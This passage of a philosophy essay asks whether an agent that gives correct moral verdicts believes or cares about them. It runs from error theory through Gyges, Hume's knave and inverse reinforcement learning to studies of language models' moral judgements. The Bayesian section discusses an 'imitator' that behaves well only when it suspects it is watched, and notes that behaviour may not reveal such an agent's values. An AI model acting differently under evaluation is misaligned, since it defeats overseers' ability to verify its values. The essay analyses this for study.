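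That precaution also explains Isserow's main objection to fictionalism. People stop pretending when it requires a large sacrifice. A woman who is desperate for money and could quietly take some from a friend may refrain because she believes it would be wrong. If she only make-believes that it is wrong, she is likely to drop the fiction just when she needs it most. Joyce can answer that she has already committed herself, like Odysseus tied to the mast. But as Isserow notes, following Nadeem Hussain and Lenman, someone who can bind herself so firmly could resolve to cooperate for the sake of her own long-term interests, and wouldn't need the fiction.

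Isserow also doubts that a moral fiction would arouse strong feelings. She says we feel for characters in films because we take up their point of view, and morality has no characters, only things like rights and duties. This objection is weaker, because there is a boy at the table when the father tells his story, and anyone can take up the boy's point of view. But then the boy's embarrassment would move the guests whether or not they also make-believed that the story was wrong.

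On another version of fictionalism, the speaker believes that, *according to the moral fiction*, the story was cruel, so she doesn't have to pretend. This is very close to a detached statement. Her belief is ordinary, and by itself it is no more likely to move her than the belief that, according to the novel, Mr Darcy is proud.

Olson's own answer is conservationism, a version of which Isserow also defends. On this view, the error theorist keeps her moral beliefs in daily life and disbelieves them when discussing philosophy. Similarly, a man who has set his watch ten minutes fast may look at it, think he is late and start to run, although he would say if you stopped him that he has plenty of time. Conservationism leaves verdicts, everyday beliefs and motives unchanged. A sceptic of this kind is sincere when she tells other philosophers that she has no moral beliefs, but she does have them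 in daily life. She is not a counterexample to premise 3 of the training argument, because she has moral beliefs whenever she sees cases in the trained way.

The last option is to repair moral language. Dines discusses how Joyce decides which ways of talking we can keep after discovering a mistake in them. People once thought motion was absolute, and they kept talking about motion after physicists corrected this. But the Polynesian concept *tapu* involves a pollution that spreads by contact and that people can wash away by ritual. If nothing has such a property, nothing is *tapu*, and using the word for something else would make it a new word. An error theorist thinks "wrong" is like "*tapu*" in this respect, so she will be replacing moral judgement even if she keeps its vocabulary.

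Some philosophers, including Svoboda, recommend that the sceptic replace her moral beliefs with attitudes. She would then call the story cruel to express her disapproval of it rather than to state a fact. Her verdicts would sound the same as before and would still motivate her, because disapproval motivates. She would have no beliefs of the kind she thinks mistaken. This may be the best description of a fully competent sceptic that error theorists have to offer.

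### What counts as believing?

Whether any of these people has stopped believing depends partly on what a belief is. On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to reason, feel and act as people who believe it typically do. A woman believes that the ice is thin if she walks round the pond, calls her dog back and is alarmed to see children on it, even if she says nothing to herself about ice. Isserow relies on something like this account when she distinguishes belief from make-belief by the emotions and behaviour that normally go with each.

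Suppose the trained sceptic finds an envelope of cash on an empty railway platform when her rent is overdue, and she hands it in. On another occasion she keeps some money that isn't hers, sleeps badly and pays it back. She draws all the conclusions we would about what she owes and to whom. The make-believer with the telephone stopped when her pretence was about to have real consequences, but the sceptic doesn't. On a dispositional account, she is a believer in nearly every respect, and her denial is one disposition among hundreds.

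The account is more complicated than this, because a person can have some of the dispositions without the others. A nervous flyer may grip the armrests for the whole flight, but he bought the ticket and lets his daughter fly alone. We say he believes flying is safe because he relies on its being safe when he makes plans. If reasoning counts for more than feeling in his case, the sceptic's indignation and guilt alone don't show that she has moral beliefs.

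Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, identifies belief by its role in reasoning. You believe a bridge will hold you if you rely on that in your plans. Even if it looks strong enough and you are tempted to trust it, you can still refuse. The sceptic says she withholds moral belief in the same way. She does infer that the father owes his son an apology, but she can call that inference detached too, like the Catholic expert's inferences about rabbinical law.

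The way the sceptic treats moral advice may show that she does not judge as we do. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, observes that we treat moral advice differently from other information. If a well-informed person tells you how much a rise in sales tax would bring in, you should normally take her word for it. If she tells you that the rise would be morally wrong, Hills thinks you should ask her why and make up your own mind, even if you have every reason to think her reliable. Not everybody agrees, but many people do treat moral questions this way. Hills concludes that a moral judgement can be a belief in a broad sense, because it represents how things are, but that it aims at understanding why something is right or wrong rather than at knowledge, as other beliefs do.

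A person who makes detached statements has no reason to stick to her own verdict when skilled judges disagree with it. If a more learned scholar tells the Catholic expert that he is mistaken about a ruling, the expert should change his answer at once, even if he never finds out why it was wrong. The sceptic claims to report what skilled judges of our kind would say, and hearing a skilled judge say it is about the best evidence she could have. So if three friends whose judgement she respects tell her that the dentist did nothing wrong, she ought to correct herself. If she goes on arguing with them, and lies awake wondering whether they have missed something, she is treating the question as one she has to settle for herself. This is a sign of commitment that her verdicts alone wouldn't reveal, though it isn't proof, since the expert might also argue because he finds the law interesting.

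Joyce uses a different test. He thinks a person's beliefs depend on what she would affirm in her most critical frame of mind, when she examines the assumptions she makes at other times. A father who tells his children that there is a wolf at the door doesn't believe it, because if someone asks him seriously he will say there is no wolf. For the same reason, the fictionalist's denials in the seminar should outweigh what she says in the shop. By this test the trained sceptic is right that she has no moral beliefs, provided she still denies every moral claim when she thinks about it as hard as she can.

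The test works well for the father with the wolf but less well for people who know themselves badly. A manager may reflect carefully and sincerely affirm that women are as good with figures as men, yet check the women's spreadsheets twice and the men's once, and be mildly surprised when a woman finds an error in his own. He believes more than he affirms when he is thinking most critically. Similarly, a philosopher may be convinced by an argument that only particles exist, and not chairs, and then look round for a chair. Joyce has to say that the philosopher doesn't believe in chairs. It seems more accurate to say that he believes the argument against them but hasn't managed to stop believing in them. The sceptic could likewise still believe that cruelty is wrong, despite believing an argument against it.

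So the two tests give different results for the fully competent sceptic, and neither clearly departs from what we ordinarily mean by "believe". Both imply that Raz's expert lacks belief in the obligation, since the expert would deny it under questioning and doesn't live by it. Someone who has only verdict competence can therefore lack moral belief on both tests.

### The expressivist's answer

Expressivists, the non-cognitivists who explain moral language by the attitudes it expresses, may think that both are tests for the wrong thing. On Blackburn's view, to believe that cruelty is wrong *is* to have a settled attitude against it, of the sort people express by calling it wrong. We can call this attitude a belief as long as we don't imagine that there must be a further state of mind behind it. A fully competent sceptic disapproves of cruelty, tries to prevent it and argues with people who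 excuse it. She thinks she lacks moral belief because she has looked for this further state in herself and hasn't found it, but nobody else has it either.

This explains why it is so hard to say what the sceptic is withholding. But she needn't accept every attitude she has. She may regard her indignation at the father as left over from her childhood, just as a lapsed Catholic may regard the guilt he still feels about missing Mass.

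Gibbard's account allows for such people. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. He illustrates the difference with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they thought were painful electric shocks. Many obeyed to the end, though it distressed them. Gibbard suggests that they accepted a norm against hurting people but were in the grip of norms about doing as one is told. For him, accepting a norm partly means being prepared to defend it when people discuss what to do.

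If the sceptic is only in the grip of our norms, she can have the trained responses without the moral judgement, even on an expressivist theory. To find out whether she accepts the norms, we would have to see whether she defends them in discussion. She defends them very well, but she says she is only arguing as one of us would. The expressivist then has to ask, as Joyce does, whether she means what she says.

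### Moral intuitions and moral beliefs

Kauppinen thinks philosophers have failed to distinguish two kinds of moral thought. A moral intuition, in his sense, is an appearance that arises spontaneously and inclines us both to believe that things are as they seem and to act. A moral belief is an ordinary belief about a moral matter, and it need not motivate anyone to act. He therefore accepts internalism about moral intuitions and externalism about moral beliefs.

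Kauppinen quotes survivors' descriptions of Hiroshima after the atomic bomb, of people whose skin hung from them and who had no faces left. He already believed that it was wrong to bomb the city, but when he reads the descriptions, the bombing also *appears* wrong to him. This experience is quite different from the belief, and it makes him more confident that the belief is true. He explains such experiences as emotions that arise from lasting moral sentiments, such as a disposition to blame people who do a certain kind of thing. This is why they motivate us, and in different ways. I may want to hide if it strikes me that I have done something depraved, or to make amends if it strikes me that I have been unjust.

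The two kinds of thought can conflict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, and sets off in his canoe to do it. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck can't go through with it. Kauppinen argues that betraying Jim doesn't seem right to Huck, whatever he believes, and that this appearance is enough to stop him.

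Huck has moral beliefs as well as intuitions. If we remove the beliefs and keep all the intuitions, we get the fully competent sceptic as she describes herself. On Kauppinen's view, she could be right that she doesn't believe the father's story was cruel, in which case premise 3 would be false. Premise 4 would also be false, at least as a claim about all moral beliefs, because some people grasp moral concepts too poorly for their moral beliefs to motivate them, even if they are rational. Yet the sceptic would still want the father to stop, because her intuition would move her without a belief. The training argument's conclusion about her motives would therefore be true, even though two of its premises would be false.

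However, we can draw that conclusion only if she has genuine moral intuitions. Kauppinen considers a psychopath to whom murder seems more seriously wrong than lying, and replies that the psychopath may have only a "social intuition", a sense that people with moral feelings would disapprove more of murder than of lying. A social intuition could be as quick and accurate as a moral one. It could lead someone to the right verdict about the dentist but leave her with no objection to being his receptionist. So a sceptic with verdict competence may have only social intuitions, and we can't tell from her verdicts which kind she has.

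Even genuine intuitions may have little force. Philosophers who have read dozens of trolley cases no longer feel much when they read another, though they still find it obvious that one shouldn't push the man in front of the trolley. Kauppinen says that they have either a very calm emotion or a mere inclination to judge, which counts as moral because they would feel angry or guilty in other cases of the same kind. This is plausible, but it means that an intuition need not always bring a noticeable motive. He also holds that intuitions attract belief. The sceptic has to resist that attraction whenever something strikes her as cruel or unfair, perhaps several times a day, and she can't check her intuition by measuring, as she could if an optical illusion made two lines look unequal.

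Kauppinen says that Huck's sense of what Jim deserves may lead him to treat Jim well, but that Huck won't rely on it when he plans or reasons about other things. An appearance affects us when the case is in front of us or vividly in mind, while a belief can also influence plans we make months ahead. So we might ask whether the sceptic makes long-term plans that only make sense if cruelty is bad. Perhaps she has stopped inviting the father to dinner. She can say, perhaps truly, that she wants to spare herself the wincing, as a man with tinnitus leaves the radio on at night. It is harder for her to explain in the same way why she has left money in her will to a charity for bullied children, since she will never meet them and will be dead when the money is spent.

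## What behaviour can show about an agent's values

A solicitor who read the sceptic's will would probably take her gift to the charity for bullied children as a sign that she cares about cruelty. He might also assume that she thinks cruelty is wrong and that she is good at recognising it. These traits don't always go together, so an observer has to ask separately whether an agent can tell right from wrong as we do, whether she believes moral claims, and whether right and wrong motivate her.

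Verdicts are good evidence of the ability to judge as we do. Nobody can fake this ability across hundreds of new cases, because verdict competence is just the ability to give the right answers, though someone who has it can hide it by pretending not to know them. Verdicts are poor evidence of belief, since they may be detached statements, and of motive, since a person may know what is right and not care.

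Conduct is better evidence of motive, though people often do the right thing because somebody is watching. It can also leave belief open. A woman who sits up all night with a sick friend may do it out of affection and have no view about her duty. Internalism would let us infer a motive from a moral judgement, but only if we already knew that the agent had made one.

### The ring of Gyges and the sensible knave

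In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns it. Gyges gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would behave alike, because anyone who could safely take other people's goods would do so. He concludes that people are just only because they have to be.

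Before he found the ring, Gyges had apparently worked like the other shepherds, and nobody could have told from his conduct what he would do with it. The ring removes the penalties for injustice. Glaucon also wants to remove the rewards for justice, so he imagines a perfectly just man whom everyone thinks wicked and a perfectly unjust man with an excellent reputation. "There must be no seeming", he says, because if people honour the just man, we can't tell whether he cares about justice or about the honours.

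Glaucon's only evidence that everyone would fail the test is his claim that all men believe in their hearts that injustice benefits them more than justice. Even if everyone did fail, it wouldn't follow that nobody had ever cared about justice. A man who would never take ten pounds from an unattended till might still take a kingdom, since a much stronger motive can outweigh a real one. Someone who passes shows that something other than reputation or fear moves her, though it might be pity or habit rather than a belief about justice.

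Hume described a more ordinary character in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but cheats when he can gain a lot without being caught or doing society much harm. In Hume's words, he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". This takes considerable moral skill, because he must know what the rule requires and what other people will notice. Hume specifies only that the knave feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy, so he may believe that cheating is unjust or have no opinion about it.

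Hume admits that it would be hard to convince the knave. Pigden, in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, thinks that, once we ignore the rhetoric, Hume has no answer at all. Hume does point out that knaves often give themselves away. They mean to cheat in moderation, but then give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation for good. This is no doubt true of some knaves, but an honest man who enjoys watching them fall doesn't see the ones who are never caught.

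Pigden argues that Jane Austen understood this better than Hume. Mr Elliot in *Persuasion* is ungrateful, avaricious and deceitful, yet he is successful and reasonably happy. Rank and charm protect people like him from the consequences of their vices, and a knave who is decent to his equals and superiors can often exploit everyone else without losing the esteem of anyone he needs. An observer would therefore learn more about such a knave's values from his servants than from his friends.

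Pigden reports that Hume also thought people who design a government should assume that every man is a knave, even though not every man is. This is a sensible precaution in a constitution, which has to work whoever gets into office, and we can take it without believing that any particular minister is a knave. To form a view of him, we need to know how strongly his conduct favours one explanation over another.

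### A calculation

Suppose an observer has concluded that the agent is either a *sharer*, who has our values and is moved by them, or an *imitator*, who gives our verdicts for purposes of her own. The observer thinks these equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. According to Bayes's theorem, she should multiply the odds by the probability that a sharer would behave as the agent did, divided by the probability that an imitator would. The figures below are invented, and each choice is assumed to be independent of the others.

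If both kinds of agent agree with us on 95 per cent of familiar verdicts, each agreement multiplies the odds between them by 0.95/0.95, and each disagreement by 0.05/0.05. Both fractions equal 1, so the odds remain 1 to 1 however many verdicts the observer sees. A hundred verdicts would give her excellent evidence that the agent is competent, but no evidence about which kind it is.

Next, the observer watches what the agent does when the right choice is against her interests and nobody else seems to be looking, as when a shop has undercharged her and hasn't noticed. Suppose a sharer acts rightly in 90 per cent of such cases, and an imitator, who sometimes doesn't bother to cheat, in 50 per cent. Each right choice multiplies the odds that the agent is a sharer by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each wrong one by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the odds start even and the agent acts rightly in nine of ten cases,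 they become 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 39.7 to 1. The probability that she shares our values rises from 50 to about 97.5 per cent. An observer who began by thinking imitators nine times as common as sharers would arrive at about 82 per cent.

If the imitator suspects that someone is watching, she may act rightly 90 per cent of the time too. Each choice then leaves the odds unchanged again. Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that an imitator would have seen through the whole test. Nine right choices out of ten then raise the probability only to about 66 per cent. It can't rise above two thirds however long the agent keeps up that record, because half of all imitators would keep it up too. The observer would therefore do better to make her test harder to detect than longer. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that a finite amount of behaviour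 may not identify the values of an agent who responds to signs of being evaluated.

Glaucon can stipulate that Gyges is invisible, that Gyges knows it, and that we know what he does. Real cases seldom meet all three conditions. For example, when the sceptic handed in the envelope she found on the empty platform, she may have wondered whether cameras were recording her.

An observer might instead count disagreements. Suppose she takes 300 cases at random and the agent agrees with us about all of them. If the agent disagreed with us in 1 per cent of such cases, the chance of finding no disagreement in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So the observer can be 95 per cent confident that the agent disagrees with us in no more than about 1 per cent of such cases.

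This holds only for cases drawn from the same population as the sample. If all 300 were about broken promises, she has learned little about how the agent would judge a painful medical procedure. If they all came from occasions when the agent knew that people were watching, she has no bound on what the agent does in private, where a sensible knave makes his exceptions. Even a rate of 1 per cent may be too high, because at that rate a bookkeeper who makes 10,000 payments a year could steal from a hundred of them.

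### One pattern of behaviour, many goals

The calculation relied on knowing how often sharers and imitators act rightly. If sharers also gave in to temptation half the time, the same ten choices would not have helped distinguish them from imitators. Computer scientists have studied how much an observer can infer without assumptions like these. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. It represents those goals as a *reward function*, a list of how much the agent values each act in each situation. The agent's *policy* is what it does in every situation.

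Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a third element, the *planner*, which is whatever leads the agent from its goals to its policy, including its biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, so she knows what the agent would do with the ring of Gyges and would learn nothing from further tests. She still can't identify the goals, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. They prove this by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

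Consider a woman who always pays her debts. All of these descriptions fit everything she does:

- She values honesty and is good at acting on her values.
- She has no goals, and pays her debts mechanically.
- In every situation, she values doing exactly what she in fact does there, and nothing else.
- She wants to cheat her creditors, but always chooses the act that serves this goal worst.

The last description reverses both the goal and the way she pursues it, and the two reversals cancel out.

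When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists normally prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program that produces the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. We can describe the woman without goals, or the woman who values whatever she does, by adding a line or two to her policy, so both descriptions are about as simple as any that fits. We can turn the honest woman into the perverse one by adding two minus signs, so those two are about equally simple.

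The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these additions are short. Someone could invent a language that described the honest woman in a single symbol, but to choose which description got the symbol, they would already have to know which was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the descriptions we find sensible are *more* complex than the silly ones, because they have to include so much detail about human irrationality. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what these people really wanted, we would have to separate the bias from the preference for each product. The conjecture is plausible, but they don't prove it, and the problem of the perverse woman doesn't depend on it.

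Opposite goals can also explain the same choice when the agent isn't perverse. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we could decide between these explanations if we could see how she reached her decision and knew what each step in her thinking was about.

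One can object that the perverse woman isn't a serious possibility. Wanting something involves some tendency to get it, so a woman who has never tried to avoid paying a debt doesn't want to cheat her creditors in any ordinary sense. This seems right, and it rules out the most extreme cases. But people do pursue their goals badly. A man who has smoked for twenty years and says every January that he wants to stop may want to stop and keep failing, or he may want to smoke and be embarrassed about it. Both explanations may predict the same number of cigarettes, but his friends should hide his cigarettes if the first is true and leave him alone if the second is.

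Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's principle that we can't infer what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. The comparison is rather loose, because what the smoker wants is a fact about him and may not be what ought to happen. Still, they are right that an observer needs assumptions about how people's goals lead to their actions, and can't get these assumptions from the actions alone.

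### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Researchers can make progress by assuming a particular planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the usual assumptions, such as that the agent always picks the best option, or that it makes mistakes but picks better options more often than worse ones. Even then, several reward functions usually fit the behaviour. This does no harm if we apply our conclusions only in the environment where we observed the agent, but they may not hold in a new one.

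They also found that a slightly mistaken assumption about an agent, such as how much it discounts the future, can lead to a very large error about its goals. Suppose a man turns down a dull job that would pay for his mother's care in ten years. If we assume he plans patiently, we will conclude that he cares little about her. But he may love her dearly and hardly be able to think beyond next month.

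Observing several agents can help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers experts who pursue the same goals in different circumstances, or with different degrees of patience. Under certain conditions, an observer can then work out their reward function, except for a constant that doesn't affect their choices. But she has to know in advance that they have the same goals. An observer of the trained sceptic can't assume this, because she is trying to find out whether the sceptic shares other people's values.

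Another approach is to find out how the agent is irrational. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that if we knew a person's behaviour and exactly how she departs from rationality, we could deduce her preferences. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent's irrationality can even provide extra information. For instance, a woman who crosses the road to avoid a bakery probably likes cake but would rather not eat it. We might not have guessed this if she had walked past. But an observer who wrongly assumes that people are rational can end up with a less accurate view of their preferences than her original guess.

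*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports mixed results on whether a program can learn people's irrationality from their behaviour, instead of relying on our assumptions about it. Learning the planner, meaning the model of how people choose actions to get what they want, could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the method required an approximate planner instead of an exact one, and the harm from the approximation outweighed the benefit of learning. The paper recommends combining data on behaviour with what we already know about human biases.

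It is also harder to infer the values of agents who are still learning, because their early mistakes may have nothing to do with what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study learners whose choices improve over time in certain well-defined ways. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring such a learner's goals and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A sceptic teaching herself our morality is a learner of this kind. If she laughs at the father's bed-wetting story in her first month, she may be callous, or she may not yet have learned to notice the boy.

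Even if we know what an agent wants, we may be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work on ordinary patients. One succeeds in three cases out of five and the other in two. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI's inner model of the disease may imply that the first treatment will succeed in four out of five of these patients and the second in one, or that the first will succeed in two and the second in four. Both models fit all the earlier observations, so we can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though we know it wants the patients to do well.

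Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out some of an agent's choices under new conditions, especially if those conditions were already common in the old setting. But they prove that we can't infer from an AI's behaviour alone how fair or harmful it believes its decisions are. This result is about belief rather than motive, but it also suggests caution when an agent who has always agreed with us judges a new kind of case differently, since she may share our values but have different beliefs about the facts.

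### How we understand other people

None of this stops us from judging people by what they do, and we are often right. We learn that one colleague is generous and another vain, others in the office independently agree, and we successfully rely on those judgments when we need to borrow money. Researchers have also inferred preferences on a much larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust accept that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The project could still succeed because nobody seriously considers some of these explanations, such as that drivers want to be in traffic jams but are bad at finding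 them.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask how people manage to agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, given that their result applies to human observers too. They answer that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation. Hume suggests where some of these might come from. He thought everyone has at least a little concern for others, and that the same things arouse it in all of us, whereas one person's ambition is different from another's. If he is roughly right, an observer has good reason to expect most people to be sharers. She also knows from her own case what tempts people, and how hard it is to be patient when tired. And because her parents told her off for teasing when she was a child, she knows that children who learn to call teasing cruel usually come to dislike it as well.

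This is a good reply to the claim that we can never learn people's values from what they do. It also explains why a conclusion that is reasonable about our neighbours may be unreasonable about other agents. Similarly, a forester in England can tell the age of an oak by counting its rings, because the tree grows in summer and stops in winter, but an equally careful count may give the wrong age in parts of the tropics that have no such winter.

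If a visitor gave the same moral verdicts as we do but didn't share our nature or upbringing, we would have no particular reason to expect her to share our values. A human child usually learns to judge cruelty and to care about it together, but the visitor may have learned only to judge it, perhaps because somebody rewarded her for correct answers. We also can't assume that her agreement with us on familiar cases will extend to strange ones, just as Wittgenstein's pupil adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then starts adding 4.

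Even the visitor's motives would be hard to test. We count handing in an envelope of cash as good evidence because we know that people want money, especially when their rent is overdue. A visitor who had no use for money would give up nothing by handing it in. To devise a choice that required her to give something up, we would first have to know some of the things she wants and what she would recognise as a sign that someone was watching.

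The trained sceptic's behaviour is much easier to interpret than this visitor's. She pays rent, gets tired, and has a body and friends like ours, so when she gives up money in private, we know roughly how much of a sacrifice it is. Her conduct can therefore be strong evidence that she cares about some of the things we care about, though it is weaker evidence that she has moral beliefs. With an artificial system that had learned its verdicts from human writing, we would first have to ask whether it wanted anything and what would count as a sacrifice for it.

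## Language models that reproduce human moral judgements

Such systems already exist. A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word. This writing includes many passages in which people accuse, excuse and advise one another. The developers then usually train the model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If you tell a current model about the father who amused his son's friends with the bed-wetting story, its answer will very probably be that this was unkind and that he should apologise.

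Few people think the model feels anything when it judges an act cruel. This makes it the closest we have to Theo, the outsider who tried to learn the word "cruel" without making sense of anyone's concern. But it has an advantage over him, because its training text contains many insiders' explanations of why they call things cruel. It therefore lets us test premise 1 of the training argument, that reliable verdicts in new cases require training one's own responses.

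We have to distinguish the verdict a model outputs, the reasons it outputs in support, and what it does when developers connect it to software that can send messages or close valves. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that even the verb "says" can make a program sound like someone who means something. Here, a model's "verdict" is the answer it produces, whether or not it has made a judgement.

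### Right answers and right reasons

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and their co-authors distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers. It is competent only if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Moral competence in this sense is more than verdict competence, which requires only the right answers, and less than full competence, which includes emotional responses.

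They call one difficulty the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate reasoning without understanding anything. Suppose a teacher sets an essay question that appears, with a specimen answer, in a book the whole class owns. She can't learn much from an excellent essay about whether the student understands the subject. Language models raise the same difficulty because their training text includes the trolley problem and decades of commentary on it.

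The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, described some remedies to his university's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026). He said examiners should write questions that are new to the models. The paper's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, which a model that judged by resemblance might mistake for incest. Examiners should also vary the details of a case. Lying to one's wife usually becomes acceptable if it protects her surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. They should vary the format too, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice. May doubts that any current system judges for the right reasons, but he thinks a future one might.

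These tests are a good way of telling a copied answer from one that depends on the facts of the case, but not a detached judge from a committed one. Raz's Catholic expert on rabbinical law would pass them all, since his rulings change when a relevant fact changes and otherwise stay the same.

### Noticing what matters

Most tests give the model a short story with everything irrelevant already removed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspected that this leaves out the hardest part of the task. They asked six models and some non-philosophers to do five things with each story: identify the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgement, and say what else they would want to know. In the first experiment, 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

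That experiment used twelve published vignettes, and no model did significantly worse than the humans at any of the five tasks. GPT-4o had the largest lead, in identifying relevant features, where its score implies that people preferred its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. That lead is modest, but the researchers had chosen the best of four to six human answers to each vignette, so the models were compared with better answers than an average person would give.

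For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant ones. Several models now did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features. In McDowell's terms, the models had trouble with salience. They resembled the party guest who judges correctly once somebody tells her that her friend is in trouble, but who wouldn't have noticed his flat voice.

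This is the best evidence so far that models can have something like verdict competence without seeing cases as we do. However, the new scenarios were both unfamiliar and cluttered, so we can't be sure which caused the difficulty. The models were also those available in early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Seth Lazar, who co-wrote that paper, has since defended the models against a different criticism. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examine MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote marking schemes. A scheme for the father's story might award marks for mentioning that the boy couldn't object without drawing more attention to himself. When models wrote free answers, they covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of what the philosophers had listed. Zhu and Lazar object that a marking scheme is supposed to list everything that might matter,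 which no sensible answer would do.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were therefore given the philosophers' task of writing rubrics. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, their rubrics covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. The models also included 2.26 points that the philosophers had left out for every one that the models missed. Forty-four per cent of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that rubrics should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

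This is convincing evidence that models have moral knowledge, but it is less clear that it shows skill in moral reasoning. Llama 3.2, a tiny model by current standards, captured 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' content, although its free answers scored only 54.4. If a tiny model does nearly as well as the best ones, listing considerations is probably easy. Zhu and Lazar say that listing them shows what a model knows, and that organising them into a reasonable answer is a different ability. The count of unique points also depended partly on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which was one of the models tested and had the highest ratio, 4.44 to 1.

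The dispute is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. A person can list twenty things that might matter about an evening and still fail to notice the one that does.

### Do the verdicts add up to a ranking?

Anyone who weighs moral considerations against each other should be able to rank wrongs, at least roughly. Suppose an officer has to choose between three targets. Hitting the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting the second would damage an ally's tanks, and hitting the third would destroy a holy site. If he thinks the first is worse than the second and the second worse than the third, he should think the first worse than the third. Philosophers and economists call this transitivity. If he instead thinks the third is worse than the first, his ranking is circular, and he can't have made every choice by avoiding the greater wrong, however well he defends each one.

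Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) take this example further in *Do large language models rank moral values?* by testing five models, including GPT-5.2. They showed each model pairs of short descriptions of wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of unfairness, and asked which was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices per model and sixty altogether. They read the probability the model gave to each answer, so they didn't have to ask the same question repeatedly.

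In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers formed a consistent ranking. The model gave every answer in the ranking a probability of at least 90 per cent in only eight sets. Only 13 sets fitted the hypothesis that a model has several consistent rankings and draws on different ones at different times, as a person who sees both sides of a question might.

The order of the options had a surprisingly large effect. The researchers compared 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which option came first, and the results differed in 26 of them. Either the model's ranking changed, or it had a ranking in only one order, or it had no ranking in either order but its inconsistencies involved different wrongs. One of Grok's rankings almost reversed when the options were swapped.

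When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, most of the inconsistency disappeared. Four of the five models now had a consistent ranking, and these four rankings were nearly the same and resembled the typical human one. A small invented example shows how averaging inconsistent answers can produce a consistent ranking. The figures are the probabilities that a model calls the first wrong worse than the second.

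| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty against disloyalty | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Disloyalty against disrespect | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Cruelty against disrespect | 30% | 90% | 60% |

In the first set of answers, the model treats cruelty as worse than disloyalty, disloyalty as worse than disrespect, and disrespect as worse than cruelty. The second set reverses all three judgements. Yet the averages rank cruelty worst, disloyalty second and disrespect third, a ranking that neither set contains. So when a study reports that models share our moral priorities, we should ask whether it averaged their answers.

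Wasson and colleagues admit that human moral choices can also depend on wording and order. They took each answer from the first word-fragment the model would produce, before it could reason. Models that reason at length may answer more consistently. Until someone shows that they do, we have little reason to think that these models weigh wrongs against each other, even when their individual answers look sensible.

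### Moral concepts inside a model

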